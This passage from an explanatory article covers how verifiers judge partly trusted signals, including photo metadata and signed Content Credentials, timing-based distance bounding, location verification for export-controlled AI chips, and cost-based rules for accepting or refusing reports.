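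Birkholz and colleagues note that an organisation can instead vouch for its own devices and trust only those. The company that hired the fake tequila carriers could have put its own trackers on the pallets, with keys it had installed. The thieves would then have had to defeat the trackers' hardware, feed their receivers false signals or leave the trackers near Washington while driving the tequila to Los Angeles.

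## What do a photo's metadata and signature prove?

The tequila thieves sent a video of a stranded truck, but the logistics company couldn't easily tell when or where it was filmed. The EXIF data in many photo files seems to settle such questions, since it often includes a time and sometimes a position. According to Kee, Johnson and Farid's *Digital Image Authentication from JPEG Headers* (2011), the EXIF standard has five main groups of fields, including one for GPS data. Manufacturers decide which fields to fill and can leave a whole group empty.

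Several devices and programs may write to the same file, and each can make its own mistakes.

| Field | What usually writes it | How it can mislead in an honest file |
|---|---|---|
| Make and model | The camera's built-in software | A program that converts the file may drop it |
| Time of capture | The camera's clock | The owner never set the clock, or flew to another time zone |
| Exposure and focal length | The camera's built-in software | The camera may not recognise an old lens |
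| Position | The phone's operating system, or a program the owner runs later | The phone may record an old position when it has no reception |
| Software and time of last change | The last program that saved the file | The only change may have been a rotation |

Unlike Tracker 17's messages, plain EXIF data has no tag protecting it. Anyone who can save the file can change the fields, and no key ties them to the picture. Kee and colleagues describe EXIF data as easy to edit. Changing a photo's date from March to June, for example, leaves the picture itself unchanged.

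### Honest files with wrong or missing data

If a photographer flies from London to New York without resetting the camera, the timestamps on the New York photos will usually be five hours ahead of local time. An investigator can often correct this kind of mistake. If one photo in the series shows a station clock, the investigator can compare the clock with that photo's timestamp and adjust the other timestamps by the difference.

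Missing metadata is harder to interpret. Many websites and messaging apps remove EXIF data when someone uploads a photo, partly because the location could reveal where the person lives. Editing programs may also drop fields or add their own.

Kee and colleagues found out how common such changes are when they tried to collect untouched photos. They downloaded about 10 million photos that the photo-sharing site Flickr labelled as originals. After they discarded duplicates, photos with missing or inconsistent metadata, and photos that showed signs of editing or resizing, only 2.2 million were left. Most of the people who posted the rest were presumably just sharing their pictures.

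How strongly missing metadata suggests forgery depends on how the photo reached the verifier. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 2% of the photos an insurer receives are forgeries. If customers send them through an app that often strips metadata, 60% of genuine photos and 80% of forgeries might arrive without any. The likelihood ratio is 0.80 / 0.60, or about 1.33, so missing metadata raises the chance of forgery only from 2% to about 2.6%.

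If customers instead uploaded original files to the insurer's own website, which leaves them intact, perhaps only 4% of honest photos would lack metadata. The ratio would then be 20, and a photo without metadata would have about a 29% chance of being forged. That chance would fall once forgers learned to fill in the fields.

### Testing the metadata against the scene

Investigators mostly use metadata as a lead. The United Nations human rights office and the University of California, Berkeley published the *Berkeley Protocol on Digital Open Source Investigations* (2020) as a guide for people who use online material to investigate war crimes and human rights abuses. The protocol divides verification into analysis of the source, the file and the content. Metadata belongs to the analysis of the file, so an investigator also has to look into who posted the photo and whether the scene fits the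 claim.

Shadows allow one fairly exact test. On level ground,

length of shadow / height of object = 1 / tan(angle of the sun above the horizon)

Suppose a photo's metadata gives the location as Washington, D.C., and the date as 21 December. The sun there gets no higher than about 28° above the horizon on that date, so every shadow must be at least 1.9 times as long as the object casting it. If a lamp post in the photo is longer than its shadow, the date or the place is wrong.

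A shadow that matches the claimed date is weaker evidence than one that contradicts it, because the sun takes nearly the same path in late October as in late February, and a forger can pick a date that fits the shadows. So investigators also compare the photo with things the forger doesn't control, such as weather records, satellite images of the landmarks, and other people's footage of the same street. If the landmarks establish the place, the conclusion no longer depends on the coordinates in the file, even if the investigator used them to decide where to look.

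### The structure of the file

The way a camera builds a file can also be evidence. Most cameras in 2011 saved photos as JPEGs, a format that makes files smaller by discarding detail. The camera splits the picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and converts each block into 64 numbers that describe coarse and fine patterns. It then divides each number F by a setting q and rounds the result:

stored number = round(F / q)

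A larger q saves more space and loses more detail. The JPEG standard lets manufacturers choose the values of q, and their choices differ. Kee and colleagues combined these values with other features of the file, such as the picture's dimensions and the number of EXIF fields in each group, to make a profile of 576 numbers. They called the profile a signature, but it involves no secret key.

The profile counts the EXIF fields but ignores their contents, so changing the date or the camera's name doesn't affect it. But a changed camera name may not match the profile, and a mismatch is a sign of tampering.

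Kee and colleagues filtered their Flickr photos further, to about 1.3 million from 773 camera and phone models. They found that 62% of the photos had a profile unique to one model, and 99% had a profile unique to one manufacturer. No single part of the profile identified models nearly as well as the whole. The EXIF counts alone identified the model for only 8.8% of the combinations of model and profile in the sample, while the full profile identified it for 69.1%. Combining the features helped because manufacturers had mixed them in different ways.

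Kee and colleagues found that none of the Adobe Photoshop versions they tested had a profile that matched a camera's. A Photoshop profile was therefore strong evidence that someone had re-saved the photo, though that person might only have cropped it. Kee and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't separate harmless changes from dishonest ones. They also say that a determined forger could reproduce a camera's profile, although popular editing software couldn't do so at the time.

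These results cover cameras and phones from 2011 or earlier. They measure how distinctive the profiles were, not how many forgeries the method caught. Forensic Focus' *Forensic Source Identification Using JPEG Image Headers* describes later work that applied the approach to smartphones. An investigator would need an up-to-date collection of profiles, since new phones and software updates can introduce new profiles.

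### Content Credentials

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group, publishes a standard for adding a cryptographic signature to a photo's history. It calls the signed record Content Credentials. According to the specification, C2PA's *Content Credentials*, the record consists of statements called assertions, which can cover the device that took the picture, the edits and other matters. The camera or editing program gathers these into a "claim" and signs it:

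claim = fingerprints of the assertions, one of which contains a fingerprint of the image

signature = Sign(private key, claim)

If anyone later changes a pixel or the recorded date, the fingerprints will no longer match. Nikon says its version of the record includes the date, the time and the camera.

*Identity Assertion* (2024), a companion specification, explains that this signature normally comes from the vendor whose hardware or software produced the claim, not from the photographer. Photographers can add an identity assertion to show that they control a particular digital identity and to state their role in making the picture.

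Since even cropping a photo breaks the camera's signature, C2PA lets the editing program sign too. A program that supports the standard records the crop, keeps the original's credentials as those of an "ingredient", and signs a new claim. Under C2PA, the viewer's software validates the signature and its time-stamp, checks whether the signing certificate has been revoked, and checks the assertions. It then does the same for each ingredient and confirms that the image still matches its fingerprint.

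A valid chain of signatures shows which vendors' products signed each step. It doesn't prove that an editing program described its changes truthfully. Apple (2026), which has a rival system, argues that a compromise anywhere in the chain can defeat this approach in a way the viewer can't notice.

The chain can also break for innocent reasons. Nikon says that neither its editing apps nor its in-camera editing can add to the record, so an honest photographer who uses them may make edits that the credentials don't list.

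### Photographing a screen

If someone displays an AI-generated picture of a flood on a screen and photographs it, the camera can correctly sign the photo because it did take it, even though there was no flood. Kee and colleagues described an older version of the same problem, in which someone prints an altered picture and photographs the print.

Sony tries to detect this with a 3D check, meant to distinguish a solid subject from a flat picture on a screen. Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution* warns that its verification reports cover how a photo came about, not "whether what the photo is claimed to show is true." Even a perfect 3D check would pass a staged accident with a real overturned car. It would also pass an ordinary photo of last year's flood presented as this year's, although a reliable date would expose that lie.

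In Apple's new system, Reference Image, the iPhone 18 Pro's camera sensor signs the raw pixels before software processes them. Apple says other cameras sign a picture only after processing, so someone who has taken over the operating system can replace the picture before the camera signs it. If the owner wants a viewable version, Apple's servers check the sensor's signature, process the pixels and sign the result.

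Apple also dates photos using its own signed time-stamps rather than the phone's clock. The phone collects one every 15 minutes on average, includes the latest with the photo, and requests another after taking the picture. If the two time-stamps are 14:00 and 14:10, Apple guarantees that the sensor captured the photo between those times. The interval would presumably be much wider for a phone with no connection.

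The guarantee covers when the sensor captured the light, so a photo taken today of a screen showing last year's flood would carry today's time. InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026) reports that developers raised this objection as soon as Apple published the design. Gregory (2026), in *Will Apple's 'Reference Image' Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?*, calls the system's capture method the most reliable yet for showing reality. But Gregory, who has campaigned for such cameras for more than a decade, notes that Apple's technical paper doesn't specify whether its fraud analysis looks for photographed screens. Apple's system also doesn't use location, so a valid Reference Image isn't evidence of where the photographer was.

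### Broken systems and withdrawn certificates

Canon and Nikon sold systems for authenticating photos long before C2PA. In November 2010, the Russian security company ElcomSoft announced that it had extracted signing keys from Canon cameras, and in April 2011 it announced that it had broken Nikon's Image Authentication System. ElcomSoft published absurd altered pictures that the manufacturers' software accepted as originals.

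Nikon (2025) tried again on 27 August 2025 with the C2PA-based Nikon Authenticity Service for its Z6III camera. Within days, the photographer Adam Horshack found that a Z6III could sign a picture taken by a different camera. Nikon suspended the service. It said only that it had identified "an issue", in a public notice reproduced in Nikon Rumors' *Nikon temporarily suspended the Nikon Authenticity Service* (2025).

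Horshack later got the camera to sign an AI-generated picture of a pug flying a plane, according to PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025). The camera signed the picture with its genuine key, so Horshack didn't need to extract the key, and protecting it better would not have helped.

In an email to users quoted by PetaPixel, Nikon confirmed a technical problem with the function that records a photo's history. It said it would invalidate every certificate issued since the service launched, and that the photos' credentials could no longer serve as proof of provenance. This was probably the right decision, since a viewer couldn't tell Horshack's signatures from anyone else's, but honest photographers who had used the service also lost their proof.

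The pug picture also kept passing after the withdrawal. C2PA's validation procedure includes a check for revoked certificates, but PetaPixel reported that the available tools skipped it by default. When Horshack forced a tool to run the check, the picture failed, as it should have. Cameras that already had certificates could keep signing photos until their owners next connected them to Nikon's cloud service. Nikon Rumors' *Nikon Image Space is no more* reported in August 2026 that the Authenticity Service was still disabled.

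Apple has prepared for a similar failure with a plan to revoke either individual photos or every photo from one sensor (quoted in *Apple Reference Image*, Tsai, 2026). If one camera is compromised, Apple could then revoke its photos without affecting most honest owners.

### Cameras and phones in late 2026

Most photographers need particular equipment to sign their photos, and some have to pay extra. Stout reports in *Sony Camera Verify now widely available* that Sony has opened its verification reports to individual photographers, who need a supported camera and a signing licence that costs $24.99 a year. As of December 2026, Sony's system covers still photos but not video. Apple's Reference Image works only with the main camera of the iPhone 18 Pro and Pro Max, and only if the owner turns it on. Google has built C2PA into the camera of its Pixel phones.

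Content Credentials are gradually becoming easier to view. In September, Google Messages on Android began showing them for photos, videos and audio, including whether someone used AI tools to make the files. Sood (2026), in *Google Messages just made it easier to spot AI-edited photos*, points out that the feature doesn't determine whether a file is real and shows nothing for files without credentials. Most authentic photos probably still lack credentials, so a missing signature is even weaker evidence of forgery than missing EXIF data.

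A verifier can make a missing signature meaningful by asking for signatures in advance. If a newspaper gives all its photographers cameras that sign photos and tells them to keep the feature on, it has reason to ask why one of them submitted an unsigned photo.

### Photos in court

Courts separate the decision to consider a photo from the decision to believe it. In US federal courts, Rule 901 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires the party offering a photo to produce enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that it is what the party says it is. Metadata can help, but testimony from a witness who was there and recognises the scene may be enough on its own. If the photo meets this test and no other rule excludes it, the jury can consider it. The other side can still argue that the camera's clock was wrong or that somebody staged the scene.

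Since 2017, Rule 902 has let a qualified person certify in writing that an electronic process produced a record accurately, or that a copy matches the original data, so a technician may not have to testify. The rule's official notes give the example of data copied from a hard drive. Even after certification, a defendant can dispute who put the data there. Content Credentials might similarly help get a photo of a wrecked truck admitted as evidence, but the jury would still have to decide how the crash happened.

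## What can the verifier measure for itself?

A GPS position, an attestation and a signed photo all come from equipment that the reporting party holds. An independent measurement is a reading that the verifier takes itself, or gets from a source the reporting party can't alter. For location, the verifier can take one with little more than a clock. It sends the device a message, times the reply and calculates how far the signal could have travelled:

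distance ≤ signal speed × (round-trip time − processing time) / 2

Nothing travels faster than light, which covers about 300 km in a millisecond. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 km in that time, according to *AI Compute Governance*, an article on locating AI chips by timing. Suppose a reply arrives 10 milliseconds after the verifier sends a message, and the device needed no time to process the message. The device is then at most 300 × 10 / 2 = 1,500 km away, where dividing by two accounts for the journey out and back. If the verifier knows that the signal travelled in fibre all the way, the limit falls to about 1,000 km.

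The 1,500 km limit holds whatever the reporting party does. The 1,000 km limit depends on the route, and the reporting party may control part of the route. A microwave link, for example, carries signals through the air at nearly the speed of light. Ordinary internet traffic takes indirect routes and waits in queues, so a common rule of thumb is that it travels at four-ninths of the speed of light. That would lower the limit to about 670 km, but someone with an unusually direct connection could be farther away than that.

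The verifier has to be just as careful with processing time. If it subtracts 2 milliseconds for the device to compute a reply, the calculated limit on the device's distance at light speed is 1,200 km. But if a faster processor needs only half a millisecond, the device could be up to 1,425 km away. A cautious verifier subtracts only the time that no device could avoid, or nothing if that minimum is unknown.

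A device can seem farther away by delaying its reply, but it can't reply faster than the speed of light allows. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) therefore calls round-trip time "one-sided evidence". A fast reply shows that the device is near, but a slow one could mean that it is far away, that the network is busy or that the owner added a delay. For example, a reply within 10 milliseconds confirms a device's claim to be within 1,500 km, because no device farther away could have sent it.

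A verifier that times a round trip reads its own clock when it sends the signal and again when the reply arrives, so the measured time includes any added delay. In a GPS position calculation, the delay added by a rebroadcaster cancels out.

### Making sure the right device replies

A fast reply is useful only if it comes from the right device. Suppose a building's entrance has a smart card reader. A thief at the door could relay the reader's messages to an accomplice near the real card, several miles away, and send back the card's answers. As in Parno's cuckoo attack, the answers would be genuine, and the card's slow signing would hide the small delay from relaying them.

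Brands and Chaum (1994), in *Distance-Bounding Protocols*, solved this by keeping the slow cryptography out of the part the reader times. The card first chooses a secret string of random bits and sends the reader a sealed version that the card can't change later. The reader then sends one random bit and starts its clock. The card compares that bit with the next one in its secret string and immediately replies 0 if they match and 1 if they don't. After many rounds, the card opens the sealed string and signs a record of all the bits.

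Comparing two bits takes almost no time, so the reader can allow very little time for processing. Each nanosecond of uncertainty adds only 15 cm to the distance. A cheat who is too far away has to guess the answer before the reader's bit arrives, and will be right half the time. The chance of guessing right in all 20 rounds is about one in a million.

The reader measures the distance to something that can use the card's key, which may not be the card itself. If the card's owner can copy the key and give it to a friend at the door, the friend will pass.

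### Several liars in several places

Timing from one place gives a distance but no direction, so a verifier needs several timing stations to determine a position. If a device claims to be somewhere in the area between the stations, any other place is farther than the claimed one from at least one station, so a single device that lies about its position will answer at least one station late.

This reasoning fails if several liars work together. Chandran, Goyal, Moriarty and Ostrovsky proved in 2009 that no protocol can securely verify a position against colluding parties in the standard classical model. According to *Position-Based Quantum Cryptography* (2010), the result holds even if the protocol uses cryptography that the colluders can't break.

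A simple case shows how colluders can pass. Two stations, West and East, are 600 km apart, and a device claims to be halfway between them. Each station sends it half of a puzzle at the same moment. An honest device would receive both halves 1 millisecond later and solve the puzzle immediately, and its answer would reach both stations 2 milliseconds after they sent the halves.

Suppose nobody is at the halfway point, but one colluder is 150 km from West and another is 150 km from East. Each receives the nearer station's half after 0.5 milliseconds, keeps a copy and forwards it to the other, 300 km away. By 1.5 milliseconds both colluders have both halves. Each sends the answer to the nearer station, where it arrives on time, after 2 milliseconds.

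*The Garden-Hose Model* (2011) explains that the theorem's proof depends on the colluders' ability to keep information and share it at the same time. Chandran and colleagues showed that verification becomes possible if the stations broadcast more data than the colluders can store. *Position-Based Quantum Cryptography* describes this assumption of limited storage as hard to justify in practice.

Colluders can also defeat protocols that use quantum messages if they share enough entangled particles in advance. Researchers had hoped these protocols would stop colluders because nobody can copy an unknown quantum state. *Quantum Cryptography Beyond Quantum Key Distribution* (2015) describes a general attack, but the number of entangled pairs it needs grows exponentially with the size of the messages, so a quantum protocol might still hold against colluders with limited equipment.

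For most devices, a more practical assumption is that the device contains a secret key that can't leave its hardware. The theorem applies to parties whose only credential is their position, so anyone who has the stations' messages can work out the answer. If the answer requires a key held only in one chip, the colluders have to forward the puzzle to that chip and wait for its reply. The delay makes the chip appear at least as far away as it really is, so collusion no longer helps. The verifier then depends on the key staying in the chip, as it does with attestation.

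### AI chips under export control

The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee on 3 December 2026 that he believed smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia's chips into China (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). A regulator would like to know where each chip is, but the chip may be in a smuggler's data center.

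A GPS reading from the chip would be weak evidence because the data center's operator controls everything around the chip, including any antenna. Satellite signals also often fail to get through a data center's walls, according to AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a report by the think tank IAPS, estimates that GPS is accurate to about 3 to 100 metres and timing to about 10 to 1,000 km. It still recommends timing, because a precise position is of little use if the smuggler can fake it, and a regulator mainly needs to know which country the chip is in.

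In the usual proposal, the regulator or a company sets up "landmark" servers at known locations. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, an unsigned working paper that builds on the IAPS report, describes the steps. The chip proves its identity with a key installed at the factory. Each landmark then times several replies, typically 20, and keeps the fastest, since congestion can only slow a reply down. The landmark converts that time into a distance, and the system uses the distances from several landmarks to work out the region where the chip must be.

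Suppose a company says that its chips are in Tokyo, roughly 1,100 km from the nearest part of China. If a landmark in Tokyo gets a signed reply within 5 milliseconds, the chip is within 750 km and can't be in China. If the fastest reply takes 10 milliseconds, a signal moving at light speed could have come from up to 1,500 km away, a range that includes part of China. To rule out China, the regulator would have to assume that the signal travelled in fibre, which depends on the smuggler's network.

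The working paper also has the landmarks time each other, then fits a curve that covers about 95% of the distances observed for each delay. The curve gives much smaller regions than the speed-of-light limit does, but it is only an estimate, and about one measurement in twenty falls outside it even when nobody is cheating. IAPS warns that someone with a private fibre line could get faster replies than the system expects, so their device could be farther away than the curve allows, though still no farther than the speed of light allows.

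Research that the working paper cites achieved a median error below 100 km in Europe. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* located one chip to within 79 km where there were many landmarks, and another only to within 298 km where the nearest landmark was farther away. Timing is least useful near a border. If a data center is 50 km from a restricted country, even a landmark right next to the data center has to receive the reply within a third of a millisecond to rule that country out, and the chip's software could easily take longer than that to sign the reply. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests supplementing timing with other network checks at such sites.

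Tee and Happel point out in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that someone with physical access to a chip might extract its key. They propose identifying each chip by small physical differences in how it behaves, which would be harder to copy than a key. In small tests they re-identified chips with up to 100% accuracy, but a regulator would have to recognise one chip among millions, some of them held by people trying to disguise them.

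A smuggler's simplest response is to stop the chip from replying. To interpret the silence, the regulator needs to know how often honest owners' chips stop replying because of repairs, resale or a firewall. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, a 2026 report from a policy research group at Georgetown University, concludes that timing would mostly produce leads that inspectors would have to follow up in person. It judges this combination of timing and inspection the most feasible of the methods it compared, but warns that the shortcomings have received too little attention.

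### What Nvidia and Congress have done

The technology is already in use on a modest scale. Researchers have built a rudimentary version for Nvidia's H100 chips, according to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026). Nvidia released its software, Fleet Intelligence, in December 2025. According to a Reuters report relayed by The Decoder, Nvidia's software works out which country a chip is in from delays in the chip's communication with Nvidia's servers.

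Customers could choose whether to install Nvidia's location-tracking software, as Tom's Hardware reported in *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs*, so a smuggler could leave it off. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require the software for "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States. These companies will use it to show the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces export controls, where their chips are. Nvidia says the software covers more than 100,000 chips. That is a small share of the millions it has sold, and foreign companies that buy chips for their own use apparently don't have to install it.

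The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require some form of location check on exported chips. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, says Nvidia's staff told him privately that the company could meet them. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays this account from MIT Technology Review, which received no response from Nvidia. Nothing is in writing, but Nvidia's decision two weeks later to require its own software makes Foster's account easier to believe.

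In mid-November the bill was one of three chip security bills senators were considering for the annual defense bill, whose final text was due in December. According to Newsroom America, the draft would accept inspections, timing or "company attestations". It therefore would not necessarily lead to independent measurement, and if the attestations are just a company's own statements, they are the kind of self-report that smugglers already make.

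*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) discusses the version that a House committee passed in March, which gives the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement. Rehman, who disclaims any legal expertise, objects that the text calls for "periodic" inspections without requiring them to be random or at short notice, so a company could move incriminating equipment before the inspectors arrived.

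### A car that recognised the test

An independent measurement can be accurate and still mislead a verifier if the reporting party can tell when it is taking place. Regulators used their own instruments to analyse the exhaust of Volkswagen's diesel cars while each car ran on rollers in a laboratory, following a fixed schedule of speeds. In September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that Volkswagen had installed software that detected this test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed and how long the engine had been running. The software ran the emissions controls fully during the test but cut them back on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

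Researchers at West Virginia University had found the discrepancy in 2014 by putting portable instruments in three diesel cars and driving them on ordinary roads. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and another 5 to 20 times, although both had met the standard in a laboratory. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit, so the instruments and roads probably did not cause the high readings.

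The laboratory's figures were correct for the cars as they ran that day. But a car with the software passed as reliably as a clean car, so the likelihood ratio of a pass was about 1. The road test worked because the software couldn't distinguish it from ordinary driving. Since 2017, the European Union has required new car models to pass a road test as well.

### Sensors on the other side's territory

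Sometimes the verifier can get a reading only by leaving an instrument with the party it distrusts. During the Cold War, the United States wanted to know whether the Soviet Union was secretly testing nuclear weapons underground. A seismometer on Soviet soil could detect smaller explosions than a distant one could, but the Soviet Union would have had physical control of it.

Engineers can put such a sensor in a tamper-sensing enclosure, which detects attempts to open it and can erase the secret key that the sensor uses to authenticate its readings. Simmons (1988), in *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy*, assumes the sensor itself can be trusted and asks how to protect its data from the monitored state, or "host", which might forge or alter the data or replace it with an old recording.

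The host may worry that the sensor will be used for spying. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, summarises the early Soviet view that monitoring a country that had not yet disarmed amounted to espionage. A host with that view will want to read every message that leaves the sensor, which encryption would prevent. An authentication tag leaves the readings legible, but the tag itself could conceal other information. Simmons showed that some digital signatures can carry a hidden message.

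A shared key, like the one Tracker 17 and its server used, would also let the verifier forge a reading that showed an explosion, and no third country could tell who had forged it.

Simmons's solution chains two or more authentication channels, so that each party supplies one and has to trust only its own. Roughly, a reading counts only if both the host's and the verifier's equipment have authenticated it. Neither party can then forge a reading alone, nobody has to keep any of the data secret, and an outside arbiter can be convinced that a reading is authentic.

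AI chips have raised the same suspicion. In the summer of 2025, China's internet regulator questioned Nvidia about claims that its H20 chips could track their location and be shut down remotely, according to an account quoted in *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (Schneier, 2025). Supporters of the Chip Security Act at the CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group, answer that companies would hold the location data and notify the authorities only if they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering. That may not reassure an owner abroad, who would have to trust an American company to do this. Timing has an advantage here because the messages need to contain little more than a random number and a signature, so an owner could record all of them and look for anything extra.

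### Costs, gaps and the people who run the servers

IAPS estimated that a basic timing system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports a later IAPS estimate of 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 each per year, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. The top figure isn't much more than the value of the server rack that thieves stole on its way to Texas, but it excludes inspectors' wages and the work of updating the chips' software. Renting cloud servers, as the demonstration on H100 chips did, could reduce the cost.

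A correct location also doesn't show who is using the chip. A Chinese company can rent computing power from a data center in Malaysia, and every chip there will pass the location check. Tech Policy Press's *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that a chip's location means little without such context, and that tracking chips in real time isn't feasible at scale. The Commerce Department announced a separate rule on remote access in November 2026, according to IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026). Enforcing it will require evidence about customers, which landmark servers can't provide.

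The regulator also has to trust whoever runs the landmarks. Nvidia runs the servers for its own software, and it earns money from the sales the software is meant to help police. CSET recommends that a third party certified by BIS run the landmarks instead. That party could still make mistakes or let an intruder in, and a landmark with the wrong recorded location would give a wrong distance for every chip it timed. In the working paper's design, landmarks can catch some of these errors by timing each other, as long as most of them report accurately.

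## How should a system act on a signal it only partly trusts?

However good its evidence, a bank eventually has to make a payment or refuse it, and either choice can be a mistake. Let p be the probability that a report is false, C the cost of refusing an honest user, and L the loss from accepting a false report. Accepting has an expected cost of p × L, and refusing has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C. The bank should therefore refuse when p × L is larger than (1 − p) × C, which rearranges to

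p / (1 − p) > C / L

The left side is the odds that the report is false. Suppose refusing an honest customer costs the bank $5 and accepting a false report costs it $50. The threshold is then odds of 1 to 10, or a probability of about 9%. In the earlier example, a report flagged "fake location" had a 45% chance of being false and a clean one had a 1.2% chance, so the bank should refuse only the flagged reports.

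If a false report would cost the bank $5,000, the threshold falls to odds of 1 to 1,000, or about 0.1%. A clean report is then about twelve times too likely to be false, and the bank needs better evidence. The code on the branch wall alone isn't quite enough, because it lowers the odds only to 1 to 931. The code and a clean report together would lower them to about 1 to 1,540 if the two were independent. But the two may not be independent, since a liar who finds a friend near the branch is probably also careful enough to avoid the flag.

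### Three policies

A bank could ignore every signal that lacks a trustworthy signature, combine many weak signals into a risk score, or require attestation. The table applies the earlier invented numbers to 10,000 reports, 200 of them false, and uses the flag as a simple risk score. Refusing an honest customer still costs $5.

| Policy | Total cost if a lie loses $50 | Total cost if a lie loses $5,000 |
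|---|---|---|
| Ignore the signals and accept everyone | $10,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Refuse flagged reports | $6,490 | $600,490 |
| Refuse flagged reports after all liars learn to avoid the flag | $10,490 | $1,000,490 |
| Refuse phones that fail attestation | $6,400 | $154,900 |
| Refuse everyone | $49,000 | $49,000 |

Ignoring unauthenticated signals makes most sense against skilled liars who adapt quickly. The flag saves the bank $3,510 while many liars are careless, but once all of them avoid the flag, the bank does worse than if it had never used it. A bank that ignores such signals also doesn't need to collect details about its customers' phones. It can still demand other proof for large payments, so it doesn't have to accept everyone, but it gives up an easy way to catch careless liars.

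A risk score works best against many thieves of mixed ability who each steal small amounts, especially if it includes records the thieves can't alter, such as the bank's own transactions. How the score combines signals also matters. *Graduated Trust Gating for IoT Location Verification* (Ootani, 2026) scored location reports from 0 to 1 with a weighted average of five checks, such as whether the implied speed was possible and whether nearby networks matched the reported position. Its main test used 10,000 simulated traces (sequences of position reports), of which 6,000 were false.

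With a pass mark of 0.7, the five checks together caught about half of the false traces. The best pair of checks did better than all five, with an F1 score of 0.84 against 0.67. (F1 combines the share of false traces caught with the share of alarms that are correct.) Ootani attributes this to checks that can't detect a particular false trace but still give it a high score, so that each "effectively votes for legitimacy." The network check had a weight of 0.20, so even a complete contradiction from it could lower an otherwise perfect score only to 0.80, still above the pass mark. Under Bayes' rule, a check that can't detect a false trace has a likelihood ratio of 1 and doesn't change the combined result.

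Attestation is most useful when altered software is the cheapest way to lie and the liar needs to use it thousands of times. In the table, attestation costs about the same as the flag when a lie loses $50, because it stops more liars but refuses ten times as many honest customers, some of whom have old phones or alternative operating systems. When a lie loses $5,000, attestation is far better than the flag, but the signal from a phone that passes still has a 0.3% chance of being false, which is above the 0.1% threshold. Google advises developers not to make Play Integrity their only defence against abuse.

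A bank could reasonably use a score for small payments, and attestation plus some evidence from outside the phone for large ones. A company shipping a $10 million server rack should expect professional thieves, so it should probably put its own tracker on the pallet and give the driver's tracking app no weight as proof of location.

### Between accepting and refusing

For $5,000 losses, refusing everyone is the cheapest policy in the table only because the table omits the bank's other options, such as accepting a report but limiting what the customer can do. Rearranging the rule gives the largest loss worth risking, which is C divided by the odds that the report is false.

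| What the bank knows | Chance that the report is false | Largest loss worth risking |
|---|---|---|
| The phone showed a flag | 45% | $6 |
| Nothing beyond the report | 2% | $245 |
| The phone showed no flag | 1.2% | $404 |
| The phone passed attestation | 0.3% | $1,470 |
| The customer showed the branch code | 0.1% | $4,655 |

The limit has to cover a customer's total payments over some period, since a thief could otherwise make many small ones.

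For a larger payment, the bank can ask for stronger proof, which takes most honest customers only a little time. It can also delay the payment while it waits for other evidence. Delay helps only if the verifier keeps the money or goods in the meantime. In the tequila theft, the thieves already had the load, so every day the company waited helped them.

Sending a case to a person makes sense when wrongly accepting and wrongly refusing would both be serious mistakes. If refusing an honest customer costs only $5, a $10 review is never worthwhile, because refusing costs less. If someone could lose their job over a mistake, several hours of review would be justified.

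Google recommends a range of responses, such as allowing an action, allowing it with limits, allowing it with limits after a CAPTCHA, and denying it. It argues that this range is harder for an attacker to replicate than a yes or no. It advises developers to watch for devices that request unusually many attestations, since such devices may be answering for bots. A developer can see roughly how many requests a device made through the app in the past hour. Google suggests first learning what is typical for the app, then asking slightly overactive devices to try again later and acting more firmly against very active ones.

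Ootani's system lets the user proceed if the score is at or above the pass mark, refuses if it is below 0.3, and demands stronger proof if it is in between. With the pass mark at 0.9, 11.4% of the simulated false traces got through. A system that refused everything below 0.9 would have let through the same share, but it would also have refused 2 of the 4,000 honest traces (0.05%). With the pass mark at 0.95, it would have refused about 57 honest traces (1.43%). Ootani's system refused no honest traces at either mark, but only because Ootani assumed that every honest user would pass the stronger check and every liar would fail it.

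That is a large assumption, because Ootani's prototype used a zero-knowledge proof as the stronger check, and such a proof can't show that the coordinates are true. Ootani acknowledges that a working system would need trusted location evidence, such as a beacon at the site.

Ootani also recorded four short traces on one Android phone. When the reported position jumped from Tokyo to Miami, the system refused it and kept refusing for the rest of the session, so the phone could not regain trust by staying still in Miami. A false position about 550 metres from the real one passed every time at a threshold of 0.7 and triggered the stronger check every time at 0.9. But the lowest score in each of the two honest traces was 0.88, so the stricter threshold would have triggered the check in those traces too. If a phone can't perform the stronger check, the system refuses instead, so one slightly odd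 reading could lock out an honest person.

### When the signal is missing

Sometimes the bank asks for an attestation and gets nothing back. According to Google's *Handle Play Integrity API error codes*, a request can fail because of a poor connection, a mistake in the developer's setup of the service, or an attack.

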